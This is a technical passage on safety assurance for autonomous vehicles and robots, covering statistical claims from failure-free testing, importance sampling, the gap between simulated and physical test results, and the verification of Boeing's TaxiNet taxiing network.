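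For example, the robot's developer might aim for 1 failure in 100,000 encounters but claim only that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000. If evidence from proofs, design reviews and earlier products justifies 90% confidence that the robot meets the goal, then about 900 of every 1,000 designs with the same evidence would meet it. Nothing is known about the other 100. The worst case is that they are only just over the claimed limit, because testing would soon expose designs with much higher failure rates. The 900 are also assumed to only just meet the goal.

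After 755 encounters each, about 893 of the 900 good designs and 47 of the 100 bad ones would have had no failures. A robot that has passed the test is therefore one of the good designs with a probability of 893/940, or 95%. The zero-failure formula needed about 3,000 encounters. In general, the confidence after *n* failure-free trials is:

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Here *θ* is the prior confidence, *ε* is the goal and *p* is the claimed limit. This statement can never support a claim stricter than the goal, no matter how many failure-free trials there are, because all 900 good designs might be exactly at the goal.

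Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to RAND's example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. If a developer starts out 90% confident that its cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to claim that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If it starts out only 10% confident, it needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

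The developer's main problem is justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car. They also suggest checking how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be safe. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who knows only that *n* out of *n* projects succeeded should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But showing from mileage alone that just one earlier car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would take over 27 billion miles without a death, so the record would have to be for something simpler than a whole car.

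A strong prior also counts for little after a failure. A single failure during the robot's test is a hundred times more likely if the design is bad than if it is good, so confidence in the claim drops from 95% to at most 16%.

Assessors can also easily be less conservative than they intend. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior depends on the question. The prior that gives the least confidence that the failure rate is below a limit can be too optimistic for estimating the average failure rate. Salako and Muhammad found a similar problem with logs that record a monitor's errors without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms. Even attempts to use such data cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

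### What a software update does to the count

Strictly, an update resets the count to zero, because the earlier miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock covers about 22 million miles a year. If the developer changes the software every month, each version gets about 1.8 million miles. That is just enough for a claim about reported crashes, but less than 1% of the miles needed for a claim about deaths.

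The old mileage counts for more when the developer is more confident that the new version is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues take the car from the previous example, whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no more miles if the developer is certain that it is at least as safe, about 19 million more at 99% confidence, and about 170 million more at 80%. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

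The last figure is surprisingly high, given that the old version needed only 69 million miles in total. This is because the developer had strong design evidence for the old version, but for the new one it has only 80% confidence in a comparison with the old. If it could justify 90% confidence in the new design directly, it could start again and need only 69 million miles.

It is hard to justify high confidence in a comparison between versions of learned software. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even in conventional programs, there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Bloomfield and colleagues think it is probably infeasible to use data from earlier versions of machine-learned components, because nobody can explain the models well enough to say what has changed. Zhao and colleagues mention a possible exception. If a simple, unchanging safety subsystem catches most of the learned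 software's mistakes, the whole car's failure rate may stay roughly constant through updates.

Developers can also limit how much they claim at once. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which a fleet starts small and expands in stages. At each stage, the developer predicts failure-free operation only for a limited period, and each period without failures supports a stronger prediction for the next.

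### The cost of simulating rare failures

Simulation avoids the danger and most of the expense of test driving, but plain random simulation is still slow at finding rare failures. Suppose a car fails in one run in a million. Three million runs without a failure would support a claim that the rate is below that level, but estimating the rate takes many more. If the failure rate is *p*, *n* runs produce *np* failures on average, with a standard deviation of about √(*np*), so the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(*np*). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million runs. If each run takes ten seconds of computing, that is about 32 years on one processor.

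Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate from road testing to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires observing 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Suppose the car fails only if the vehicle ahead brakes hard and a pedestrian steps out at the same moment. Each event has a probability of 0.001 and they are independent, so both happen in one run in a million. The engineers raise each probability to 0.5, so a quarter of the runs end in failure. To correct for this, they count each failure as (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004. The average over all runs is 0.25 × 0.000004, which is again one in a million. Estimating this probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes 300 runs instead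 of 100 million.

The general formula is:

estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) Σ *F*(*xᵢ*) *P*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is everything that happens in run *i*, and *F* is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. *P* is the probability of *xᵢ* in normal traffic, and *q* is its probability in the altered simulation.

The method works well only if *q* makes all the important failures common. Suppose the same car has a second, unrelated way to fail, also with a probability of one in a million, and the altered simulation makes that failure a thousand times rarer. The true failure rate is two in a million. But the second kind of failure will almost certainly not appear in 300 runs, so the estimate will still be close to one in a million and nothing in the results will look wrong.

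### Learning where the danger is

In real traffic, engineers rarely know which combinations of events to make more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to find them. The network controls the vehicles around the car under test. Most of the time these vehicles behave as in recorded traffic, but at selected moments the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Training rewards the network for making the resulting estimate of the crash rate more precise.

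Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost nothing that happens in traffic is relevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, which is why the method is called "dense". In a comparison where the only goal was to cause crashes, they removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the rest learned to cause more crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

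In the basic test of the full method, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6 million runs in normal traffic and about once in 300 in the altered traffic. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Reaching the chosen precision took 190 million runs in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The speed-up was similar for a second driving model that the network had not trained against. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan, where it reacted to virtual traffic.

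This is strong evidence that the method saves runs. Michigan Engineering (2023) quotes Feng as expecting it to help with medical robots and aircraft too. But Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased" in the sense that, on average, they match the results of the simulated normal traffic. This doesn't show that the simulated traffic matches traffic on real roads.

### Events missing from the simulation

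More runs cannot reveal a kind of event that the simulation never generates. Suppose the delivery robot's simulator includes pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users, but omits people carrying mattresses because nobody thought of them. On real pavements, people carrying mattresses make up 1 in 100,000 encounters, and the robot fails to recognise half of them. This adds 5 failures per million encounters, so if the simulated rate is 1 per million, the true rate is 6 per million. After a billion runs, the estimate will still be 1 per million, with a smaller margin of error.

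Importance sampling doesn't help, because it can only make an event more common if the model already includes it. In the formula, *P* is zero for a person with a mattress, so if an engineer forced such a run and the robot failed, the failure would have zero weight. A search for failures has the same limitation unless someone adds mattresses to the things it can try.

Reviewing real encounters can put an upper limit on how often the robot meets a kind of encounter that the simulator leaves out. Suppose people review 30,000 randomly chosen encounters from real pavements and find none of a missing kind. By the zero-failure formula, they can be 95% confident that missing kinds make up less than 1 in 10,000 encounters. In the worst case, the robot fails in all of those, so the developer can claim only that the total failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, even if simulation supports 1 in a million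 and the simulator is perfectly accurate about everything it includes. To reduce the allowance for missing kinds to 1 in a million, people would have to review 3 million encounters and again find none.

This is still easier than testing the robot for the same number of encounters, because anyone can record what happens on a pavement without a robot and without putting people at risk. But the reviewers have to recognise what is new, and the recordings must come from the places where the robot will work.

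## How closely do simulated results match physical ones?

A simulator that includes every kind of encounter may still get the outcome wrong. Engineers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding physical run the reality gap. Much of this gap is harmless because it doesn't change the verdict, as when a simulated robot stops 4 cm earlier than the real one but both stop well short of the pedestrian.

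The gap between simulated and physical results matters to an assurance case when it changes a test's verdict. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two such errors. False confidence occurs when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm is the reverse. A false alarm wastes engineering time, but false confidence can put a dangerous machine on the street, so an assurance case needs a separate figure for it. Suppose engineers repeat 1,000 simulated tests on the real robot and 990 verdicts agree. If the real robot failed 12 times and only 2 of those tests had failed in simulation, the simulator missed 10 of the 12 failures despite 99% overall agreement.

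### A hesitant pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated and physical verdicts for a full-sized car, a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo 3.5. They ran the physical tests on a track at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and used laser scans and photographs to make a detailed copy of the track for their simulator.

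They tested one scenario, in which the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. They varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so this leaves little room between the bumper and a pedestrian directly ahead.

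Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues plotted the results and chose seven tests for the track: two failures, three passes close to failures, and two passes surrounded by other passes. They left out another group of failures, in which the pedestrian waited longest, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. Eight people took half a day to set this up and another half day to complete about 25 runs.

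| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 8 | 5, including a collision | 3 |
| Safe, but close to failures (3 tests) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Clearly safe (2 tests) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

This is good evidence that simulation can find tests worth running, but much weaker evidence about how often a test that is safe in simulation fails with a real car. In the one safe test that went wrong, the simulated car had kept 5.85 metres away, and the real car came within 1.94 metres. Even if the 15 runs of safe tests had been a random sample, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%, at 95% confidence. But the runs were repeats of five tests, and the researchers had picked three of them because they lay close to failures, where mismatches are more likely than in ordinary driving.

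Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes of the mismatches. An error in the satellite position could put the car in the wrong starting position. The dummy's platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. The simulated laser scanner produced fewer points than the real one. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the laboratory, which changed its timing.

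To remove some of these causes, the researchers simulated each test again five times, using the pedestrian's movements recorded on the track. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately.

Fremont and colleagues also measured the worst deviation between the simulated and real paths, in both position and timing. In the four track runs with good enough position data, it averaged between 5 and 11 metres or seconds. A guarantee about simulated runs could carry over to real ones if engineers could show that the deviation never exceeds some limit, and if the simulated runs had a margin larger than that limit. But the largest margin among the seven chosen tests was 3.45 metres, so none had enough. The team concludes that its simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

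### Both errors in one small car

Simulation can give both false confidence and false alarms about the same vehicle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested two kinds of driving software on a small robotic car, using indoor tracks with obstacles, and repeated the tests in a simulated copy. The modular system detects obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path and follows it. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. The researchers had trained it on real images from the first room.

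| Software and test | Failures in simulation | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, first room, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, same test | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator therefore overestimated one system's performance and underestimated the other's on the same track. It underestimated the end-to-end system in the first room but overestimated it when the car moved to another, probably because the simulated images differed from the network's training images in the first room and hid the unfamiliar background in the second. Underestimating performance in one place does not mean a simulator will do so elsewhere.

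The researchers also put the real car on the track while feeding the modular system entirely simulated sensor data. The system failed in 2 of 8 runs, which looks closer to the real result, but the car hit a different obstacle. When they instead inserted virtual obstacles into real sensor data, a method called mixed reality, the failure counts matched the real ones in all three rows of the table. Mixed reality still needs the real room and car, so it is slower and more expensive than simulation and cannot replace the millions of runs needed to study a rare failure.

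These results come from only a few runs with a toy-sized car and a simulator whose images were not fully realistic. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, though not equally large, with full-sized vehicles and industrial simulators, but they did not test this.

### Realistic images and matching verdicts

A much larger body of research measures other parts of the reality gap. The 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of automated driving, selected from 4,195 publications. Of these, 179 try to reduce the gap and 56 only measure it. The measurements fall into four main families:

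| What the studies compared | Examples | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | Similarity of images, share of objects detected | 107 |
| Driving behaviour | Speed, path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | Acceleration, steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | Collisions, time to collision | 34 |

Only 61 studies used at least two of these families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. Only eight studies reported how often the system passed or failed, or how often a human had to take over.

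Most of this research therefore does not establish whether a simulated test gives the same result as a physical one. A difference in the images matters only if it changes what the car does enough to alter that result. Making the simulated sky a more accurate blue may have no effect on braking, but a difference that nobody can see may have a large effect. Suppose the simulated camera delivers perfect images, but 0.1 seconds sooner than the real camera does. At 10 metres per second, the real car travels a metre further before it brakes. If the simulated car stopped 0.6 metres short of a pedestrian, the real one would hit them.

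Comparisons of recorded images also leave out feedback, as open-loop replay does, and a neural network may process two images differently even when they look alike to a person. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want each study to trace how a difference between simulation and reality affects the system's behaviour and the test verdict. They also call for public collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail. Such collections would be new to the field, where 80% of the studies released no code or data. The mapping covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so developers may have better comparisons that they have not published.

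### Disagreement between simulators and between runs

Different simulators can also give different results for the same test. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three widely used simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Across their experiments, on average, 47% of the failures found by searching with one simulator also occurred in the others. When the search ran on two simulators at once and favoured scenarios where their results agreed, the share rose to 70%.

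Less detailed simulators can miss many failures. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared fast simulators with slower ones that model the physics in more detail. The fast simulators give the driving software the exact position of every obstacle and simplify the vehicle's motion. The fast and detailed simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. In tests where another vehicle cut in front of the car, six searches of about 600 runs each with the fast simulator found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches that used only the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in about half as many runs.

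SimFusion learns to predict where a fast simulator will agree with a detailed one, and uses the fast one only there. It found twice as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. But the researchers also rechecked a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, and 20% of those with a crossing pedestrian failed in the detailed one. The search concentrates on dangerous scenarios, so this rate does not apply to ordinary driving. Even so, a method that finds many failures may be unsuitable for showing that failures are rare.

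Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with reality. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone. However, the researchers checked the predictions against a digital twin, which is a third simulator that imitates a particular vehicle. If none of the three simulators models water on a camera window, they can all make the same wrong prediction.

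Repeated runs of one simulator can also give different results. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) judged a third of driving scenarios in the popular simulator CARLA to be potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

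Variation between repeated runs may come from the simulator, the driving software or the connection between them. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) mentions message delays and small changes in a neural network's running time. Fremont and colleagues used a simulator that always behaves the same way, but their five repeats still differed because of the Apollo driving software or its link to the simulator.

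Flaky tests make the reality gap harder to measure. Suppose a car fails a scenario in half of all runs, both in simulation and in reality. The simulator reproduces the failure rate exactly, but if engineers run the test once in each, the results will disagree half the time. In a quarter of the pairs, the car will pass in simulation and fail in reality, which will look like false confidence. One of the failing tests at GoMentum had two unsafe runs and two safe ones on the track. For such scenarios, engineers need to repeat the test both in simulation and on the track and compare failure rates.

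### What paired tests can establish

How much can a very low simulated failure rate contribute to a claim about the real system? Every real failure belongs to one of two groups. Either the simulation of the same encounter also fails, or it passes. The first group cannot be larger than the simulated failure rate, and the second is false confidence. Therefore:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + false-confidence rate

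Here the false-confidence rate is the share of all encounters in which the simulation passes and the real system fails. The inequality holds regardless of how the two kinds of failure are related, provided the simulated encounters are as varied as the real ones and occur in the same proportions.

Suppose the delivery robot fails in one simulated encounter in a million. Its developer then repeats 300 representative encounters physically and finds no case of false confidence. The zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence only that the false-confidence rate is below 3/300, or 1%. The limit on the real failure rate is then 1% plus one in a million, so the simulated rate has almost no effect on it.

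| Paired tests without false confidence | Limit on the false-confidence rate | Limit on the real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 100 in a million | 101 in a million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 2 in a million |

At the pace of the GoMentum team, 3 million runs would take about 164 years, even without ever changing the scenario.

If the real robot passed all 300 physical tests, those tests would show that its failure rate is below 1% even without the simulator. Without further assumptions, paired tests cannot justify a strong claim about rare failures, even if a large number of simulated runs succeed.

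Paired tests, which run the same encounter physically and in simulation, are more useful for common events. Suppose the robot stops unnecessarily in 5% of simulated encounters, a rate measured precisely over millions of runs. If the simulation reproduces every unnecessary stop in 300 paired physical tests, the real rate is at most about 6%. Without the simulation, 15 unnecessary stops in 300 physical tests would show only that the rate is at most 7% to 8%. Sim2Val, a method described in Lambertenghi and colleagues' mapping, similarly uses paired measurements to estimate real performance more precisely.

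### Ways to tighten the limit

Developers can compare safety margins instead of pass or fail verdicts, which discard information. Suppose that in 99 paired tests, the real robot's closest distance to a pedestrian was never more than 0.8 metres smaller than the simulated distance. If the next encounter is of the same kind, the chance that the real distance will be more than 0.8 metres smaller is at most 1 in 100. This is a simple form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to calculate a range for the next one. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that its guarantee generally holds on average across test cases, not for each scenario. Lowering the chance to one in a million would also take about a million paired tests.

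To establish a lower limit, a developer needs evidence about errors that the tests did not sample, and validated physics can supply some. Stopping distance depends on speed, reaction time and grip, which engineers can measure separately and over a wide range. Suppose these measurements show that the simulated distance to a pedestrian is never more than 1 metre too large. Then any simulated run with more than 1 metre to spare must also pass in reality. If only 1% of simulated encounters have less to spare, every case of false confidence must be among them. The developer can draw the 300 paired tests from that 1%. If none shows false confidence, the overall rate is below 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times lower than the limit from the same number of tests drawn from all encounters.

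The argument then depends mostly on the claim about 1 metre, so the assurance case must support that claim. A common shortcut is to assume that errors follow a bell curve. If they average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, an error above 1 metre has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. But 300 tests can check the curve only near its middle, and the errors may not follow it at all when a wheel is on wet leaves.

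A simulator validated under some conditions can be inaccurate under others. In the small-car study, the simulated car's turning radius was about 14% too small for right turns and 45% too small for left turns. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the model was calibrated on right turns. Engineers therefore speak of simulation credibility, the justified degree of trust in a simulator for one particular use. Steimle and colleagues report that experts still commonly check a simulation by comparing its graphs by eye with graphs from test drives, which usually leaves no objective evidence that the match is good enough.

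Comparing components one by one takes less effort than repeating whole encounters, and it helps locate errors. When the small car's modular system failed in half its real runs but none of its simulated ones, the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles in both settings. All the runs then succeeded, and the difference between the simulated and real paths shrank from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The error was therefore in the simulated sensing. But accurate components do not guarantee an accurate whole, because a small camera delay and a small steering error may each be tolerable alone but cause a crash together.

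Conservative modelling makes the simulator stricter than reality. If the real robot always brakes at 1.4 metres per second squared or more, its developer can simulate braking at 1. Waymo similarly gave its simulated software delays near the top of the range on real cars. If every real failure also occurs in the stricter simulation, the false-confidence rate is zero and the real failure rate cannot exceed the simulated one. The stricter simulation also produces more false alarms, but even if the simulated failure rate rises from one in a million to ten in a million, the result is still far stronger than 1%.

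It is hard to show that stricter settings make every encounter more dangerous. A robot with weak brakes may roll past a doorway before a child runs out, whereas good brakes would have stopped it in the child's path. Fremont and colleagues found no simple relation between the pedestrian's timing and the collisions in their simulations. Conservative modelling is easier to defend for a narrow claim, such as stopping in a straight line for someone already in view, than for a claim about everything that happens on a pavement.

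### Learned and reconstructed simulators

Developers increasingly use simulators that learn from recordings of real streets or reconstruct those streets. In the 2026 mapping, 41 studies generate or alter sensor data and scenes, mostly with neural networks, and 28 build simulations from driving logs, crash reports or similar records. The resulting scenes can look much more realistic than older graphics. Eighteen of the mapped studies use scores that compare the statistics of a whole set of generated images with those of real ones, so a score can be excellent even if a cyclist disappears from a few images.

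According to the 2025 small-car paper, neural methods still produce artefacts and hallucinated objects. The methods also do not correct errors in the vehicle's motion, because they change only what the sensors receive.

Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that a learned simulator can match a recording and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. They recommend checking views from new positions, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time, and agreement between sensors. They also want developers to keep the data for these checks separate from the data used to train the simulator or the driving software.

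In one inexpensive check, engineers could drive down a street in the left lane and again in the right lane, reconstruct the street from the first drive alone, and generate the view from the right lane. If the driving software first detects a parked van at 40 metres in the real right-lane recording but at 60 metres in the generated one, the simulator makes the van too easy to see. This would test how well the simulator generates new viewpoints, but not whether a simulated cyclist reacts realistically when the car cuts in.

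The limit on false confidence is also harder to tighten for these simulators. In a conventional simulator, engineers can set braking strength to a value measured on the road and then make it stricter. A network that generates images of rain may have no such number for how well a pedestrian stands out. Engineers can make the network generate heavier rain, but they would still have to show that a pedestrian in the generated rain is at least as hard to detect as one in real rain.

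## How do proof and simulation combine for a neural network that steers an aircraft?

Boeing's TaxiNet steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A neural network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, in metres, and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line. A conventional controller turns these two estimates into a steering command. Boeing developed the system for a research programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, as a prototype that is not intended for deployment.

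Several teams have studied TaxiNet by simulation, image tests and proof, which makes it a good example of how these kinds of evidence can be combined. However, the name covers several different networks, and the teams checked them against different limits, so a result for one network may not apply to another.

### Failures in the flight simulator

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested this in X-Plane, a flight simulator that generated the camera images and modelled the aircraft's motion. They varied the aircraft's distance along the runway, its offset from the centreline, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day (6 am to 6 pm). Boeing did not tell the outside researchers which images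 it had used to train the network, so they could not know where the training data had gaps.

Each run lasted 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline and point up to 30 degrees away from it, the researchers relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement only 55% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. These figures come from a copy of the network that the researchers trained themselves after Boeing shared its training parameters.

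Plotting the results against each condition revealed three main causes of poor performance. The system performed badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway where another runway crossed at about 1,450 metres, because the markings were obscured there. The third cause was the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. On clear days, performance was good at noon but poor at 2 or 3 pm, although the runway was still brightly lit. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared.

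When the failed runs were repeated with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates, every run met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller.

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network in several ways, using the same number of images each time:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
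| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| More evenly spread sample of the same conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

If each version had about 4,000 runs, the last two left the runway about 24 and 20 times, which is too close to say which is better. The drop from 9.1% is far too large to be chance. But the last version still tended to stray several metres at the intersection, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers used extra images of the intersection to retrain the version that had passed 82% of its runs. This fixed one behaviour but damaged others, and the pass rate fell to 73%.

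The researchers say that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system. But it is not an estimate of the failure rate in service, because few aircraft would start taxiing 8 metres off the centreline at an angle of 30 degrees. The improvement may not carry over to other runways, because the new training images and the test runs came from the same simulated runway and a similar range of conditions.

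### From errors on images to the chance of leaving the taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the risk of failure for an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead, using a 24-layer version of TaxiNet that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The aircraft fails if it gets more than 8 metres from the centreline, which takes it off the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees away from it, which would make it hard to manoeuvre. These limits are looser than the original requirement of 1.5 metres, which the network would have had trouble meeting, since its average error on 11,108 test images was 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading.

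Modelling the camera, the scenery and a large network in detail is impractical. The researchers replaced all three with tables of how often the network is wrong. They sorted positions into five bands across the taxiway and headings into three classes, and counted the network's estimates for each true value. For heading, the result was:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
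|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages become probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. At each step, the model draws an estimate of position and heading from the tables. The controller uses the estimate to steer left, right or straight on, and the aircraft moves to a new band or heading. The model checker PRISM then adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in failure.

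The most likely path off the taxiway can be traced by hand from the published tables. The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. With a probability of 26.6%, a wrong estimate makes the controller steer right, usually because the network estimates that the aircraft is heading left. The aircraft is then right of the centreline and heading further right, so the controller should steer left. With a probability of 19.9%, it instead goes straight on, which takes the aircraft to the outermost band. There, it goes straight on again with a probability of 17.2%, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway this way, and paths to the left add almost nothing.

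Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime monitor. Using 5,554 other images, they looked for patterns inside the network that occurred with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern occurred in 755 of those images, and the network was wrong on every one. When the monitor finds such a pattern, the system discards the image and takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. The monitor rejected 18% of the 11,108 images. The network's average error on the rest was somewhat lower, at 1.07 metres and 6.4 degrees.

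Calculating from the tables with and without the monitor gives these approximate risks:

| Failure | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway within three decisions | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns more than 35 degrees within three decisions | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Either failure, for each later decision | 2% | 1% |

The monitor roughly halves the risk, but even 1% per decision is far too high for an aircraft.

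The true risk could be higher still, because the model draws an independent error at each step. In the simulator study, the causes of failure persisted. The intersection affected about 150 metres of runway, and the shadow stayed in view for hours, so one shadow could cause several wrong estimates in a row. The model also treats the monitor's retries as independent. Ten rejections in a row would then have a probability of about 3 in 100 million, but ten pictures of the same glare are likely to fail together. The model also assumes that the aircraft stays still while the camera tries again.

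Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the test images are representative and conditions do not change afterwards. They also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but the calculation became too slow beyond three decisions.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) builds such intervals into the control system. Its "shield" blocks a steering command unless the command is safe enough for every error rate within the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways operation can differ from the test data. A new controller may bring the aircraft into some positions more often, but error rates listed separately for each position remain valid. New surroundings may change the error rates, and then the guarantee holds only if the new rates still lie within the intervals. With thousands of images, the intervals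 are narrow and leave little room for error rates to change with the weather. For the 67.5% in the table above, a 95% interval extends only about 1 percentage point either way.

### Safety when the network may report anything

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) takes another approach, which uses no error rates. It allows the network to output any position at any time, however wrong, and calculates which outputs the rest of the system can tolerate.

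The researchers used a simple model of the controller and the aircraft's motion, with three position bands and three headings in its smallest version. A model checker confirmed that the aircraft never fails if every estimate is correct. They then worked backwards from the failures to find the estimates that lead to them. Ruling out only those estimates gives the "weakest assumption". In the model, a network can cause a failure if and only if it violates this assumption.

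Suppose the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to the right of the centreline and heading more than about 12 degrees to the right, so it must steer left. Of the nine possible estimates, three make the controller steer left, and the other six lead to a failure. One of the three acceptable estimates is "near the centreline, heading right", which gets the position wrong but still produces the correct command. Learned components usually lack requirements derived from the safety of the whole system, and this analysis gives engineers one. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, their industry partner uses such results to help write requirements for the network.

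Checking this requirement directly requires the aircraft's true position, which is unavailable while it taxis. The researchers therefore derived a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates, and used it as a runtime monitor. The smallest version has seven states, one for each safe combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. The monitor can track these states because the aircraft starts from a known position, the estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine how the aircraft moves. If the next estimate would produce a command that leads to a failure, the monitor aborts.

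In the model, this monitor prevents every failure, no matter how bad the network is, but it aborts often. With the published error rates, it would abort by the second decision in about 8% of runs. The probability of an abort approaches 100% as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft's motion being accurate. A crosswind that pushes the aircraft sideways at 0.1 metres per second would take it off the taxiway after 80 seconds. If the network kept estimating that the aircraft was on the centreline and heading straight, the monitor would accept every estimate, because in the model an aircraft that always steers straight never leaves the line.

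### Proofs that include the network

The proofs so far leave out the network's internal workings. Katz, Corso and colleagues included them in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), but for a much smaller network. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers reduced the original colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey images of 8 by 16 pixels, which cut each input from 216,000 numbers to 128.

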